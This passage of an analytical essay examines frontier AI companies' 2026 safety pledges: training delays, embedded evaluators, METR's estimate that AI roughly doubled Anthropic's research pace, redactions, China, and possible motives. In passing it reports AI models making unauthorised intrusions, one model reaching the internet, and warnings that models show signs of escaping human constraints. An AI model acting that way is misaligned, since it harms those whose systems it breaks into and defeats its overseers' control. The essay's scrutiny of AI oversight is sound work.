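If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the waits would keep its researchers on older models for a total of 56 days. If each new model sped up research by 20% compared with the one before, the company would lose about 11 days' worth of research. This promise would be almost impossible to check without an independent observer inside the company, because Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier, and nobody outside can see when a model finishes training or what staff use it for.

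Embedded evaluators could solve that problem. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei wants them to verify that a developer follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

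For a company, the main drawbacks of letting evaluators in are the staff time it takes, the risk of leaks and the chance of embarrassing findings. This promise is also easier to check than the others, because an evaluator can say publicly whether a company gave it access and how much it could see.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already been working inside Anthropic for a month when Amodei made that promise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

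Amodei's promise was therefore partly to continue something Anthropic was already doing, but it also went further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have the unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models that one might expect with "employee-like access".

To assess whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare the company's rate of progress since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one.

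That figure is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and performance on messier work may be improving more slowly. Even so, every estimate is above 1, and METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

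METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. That share matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts a model as "highly capable", and so potentially subject to a delay, if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives 2.4 at the top of the confidence interval. These rough estimates fall on both sides of a doubling, so they don't settle whether Anthropic has reached that threshold, though Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it has.

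In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this account with the less reassuring private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

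In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This does not amount to a lie by Anthropic, but the public version of its report left out doubts that bore directly on a promise to delay. Outsiders know about those doubts only because Anthropic let METR read the private version.

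The public still can't judge most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

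Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions, since revealing capabilities is dangerous in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Outsiders can check most safety promises without learning how capable a company's models are, but checking a promise to go slower requires knowing how fast those models are improving. With that information redacted, outsiders have to trust the evaluator. One solution would be to show the full evidence to a few officials. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence.

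METR's report can't show whether the September pledges slowed Anthropic down, because more than eleven of the roughly thirteen months it measured came before Amodei's essay, and the models that Anthropic tested in October reflected much earlier decisions. The figure of 1.9 is more useful as a baseline. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If a similar assessment in late 2027 found Anthropic's progress back near its old rate, deliberate pacing would be one plausible explanation.

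### Faster models in November

Public progress did not slow in the weeks after the pledges. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), the new score was ahead of the earlier trend, on which a five-point gain would take more than four months. By November 17, Epoch had found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. When competitors are this close, even a delay worth two or three points matters.

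These releases didn't break a promise, since Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast". He and the executives who endorsed him had not said what rate would be too fast, so it is hard to imagine a release that would have broken their promise. The day after the essay, Berkowitz wondered whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant.

Public releases are also a poor measure of speed. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that even released models are getting harder to measure.

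A developer could therefore appear to slow down by releasing fewer models while its own researchers used increasingly powerful ones to build the next. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies already had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Such a policy would protect customers from a dangerous model, but it would not slow recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the company. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

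### The argument about China

American developers often cite China as a reason not to slow down, and Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only for as long as the lead American companies have over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. He thinks that if the companies slow down by more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead and threaten national security.

This argument limits how long a slowdown can last but doesn't rule one out. If the American lead were six months and every other American developer waited too, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up just under a quarter of it. If the others carried on, the delay would reduce Anthropic's own lead but not America's. Competition with China is therefore a much stronger reason to oppose a long industry-wide pause than to oppose a short delay at one company.

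Amodei also proposed agreements with authoritarian governments. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require developers to test models before release, and the hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. By METR's figures, for example, Anthropic could slow from 1.9 times its old rate to 1.4 times and still be improving faster than it did before October 2025.

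In September Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. There has been some change since. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

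These statements aren't binding, but they may still be informative because both governments would lose from an AI that neither could control. They don't yet give American developers a Chinese promise to rely on. Meanwhile, a company that skips a delay can use China as an excuse by saying it acted for its country.

### Five explanations for the restraint

Observers have explained these events in at least five ways. These explanations are compatible but lead to different predictions.

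| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fear after incidents | Restraint soon after an accident, mostly at the company that had it, and aimed at the cause |
| Threatened legislation | Visible promises when lawmakers seem ready to act, and less restraint once the threat recedes |
| Share offerings | Reassuring words before a sale of shares, but few acts that might reduce growth |
| Sincere belief | Sacrifices without an accident, including some that outsiders can hardly see |
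| Rivalry for esteem | Quick public matching of rivals' promises, especially visible and inexpensive ones |

Fear after incidents explains OpenAI's conduct very well. It slowed work on Astra after the Hugging Face breach and stopped training its strongest models after one of them reached the internet. The second pause lasted eleven days, and new safeguards addressed the problem that had caused it. Fear explains less about Anthropic, which delayed its training run without an emergency. However, Anthropic's models had also made unauthorised intrusions, and Amodei urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face breach had been its own.

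The timing of the pledges is also consistent with a response to the threat of legislation. Amodei's essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. By the time Amodei announced the training delay on November 30, the balance of power in Washington was about to change and demands for new restrictions were growing. The threat never clearly receded, so nobody can yet tell whether the restraint would have weakened if it had.

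Amodei argued, though, that any federal law should be mostly a floor, leaving states free to go further, which would be an odd position if he only wanted to avoid regulation. Critics such as Sacks would answer that a leading company can gain from strict rules if its competitors find them harder to meet. If so, one would expect Anthropic to ask for rules it already satisfies, and some of its proposals fit. The five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November, as listed by Mowshowitz, include embedded evaluators and a speed limit, and Anthropic had already taken voluntary steps on both. But a sincere company would also try a practice before asking legislators to require it, so this evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic was sincere or seeking an advantage over its competitors.

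Of the possible motives for the pledges, selling shares explains the least. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion, and a reputation for responsibility might reassure some buyers. But Anthropic also told those buyers that safety work had delayed its training and might slow its growth, and it announced the 14-day wait after the sale, when it no longer needed to persuade them. OpenAI postponed its own offering. Altman may have had other reasons for that, but OpenAI would presumably have gone ahead if its safety talk had been meant mainly to sell shares.

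Anthropic's training delay and the 14-day wait suggest sincere belief. The wait brings little public credit because few people understand it and hardly anyone can check it. METR's assessment also supports Amodei's factual claim that AI was speeding up its own development. The outside team was unpaid and had not expected substantial acceleration, but it found that AI probably was having this effect. The record before the autumn fits less well. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, and in June it argued that pausing alone would have no wider effect. Anthropic may have changed its mind because the facts changed, but a company that believed the danger was extreme might have delayed for longer than six weeks.

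Rivalry for esteem best explains how quickly the leaders spoke. Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman did the same within hours. On November 30, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Leaders who feared only another accident would have had no reason to keep pace with each other's essays. The promises also spread as Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts. Six companies signed an accord that required little, while the delays described here came from only two.

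Companies can also gain esteem by holding something back. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced together that their unreleased models had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The two rivals could evidently agree on restraint when the danger was specific and publishing would have helped attackers immediately. They also lost little credit, because the announcement still showed how capable their models were. Delaying training offers no similar chance to show capability, since it makes a company's next model arrive later.

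What Anthropic does in January may help show whether it is acting mainly for esteem or because it believes what Amodei wrote. It has said that it won't start its next training run before then, and OpenAI's best model already matches Anthropic's. If the safety work is unfinished in January, a company acting mainly for esteem will be tempted to start anyway, because outsiders have already given it credit for the delay and can't see whether the work is done. A company that believes what Amodei wrote should wait longer. The evaluators are the people most likely to know whether Anthropic started before finishing the work, but they can say so only if Anthropic lets them.
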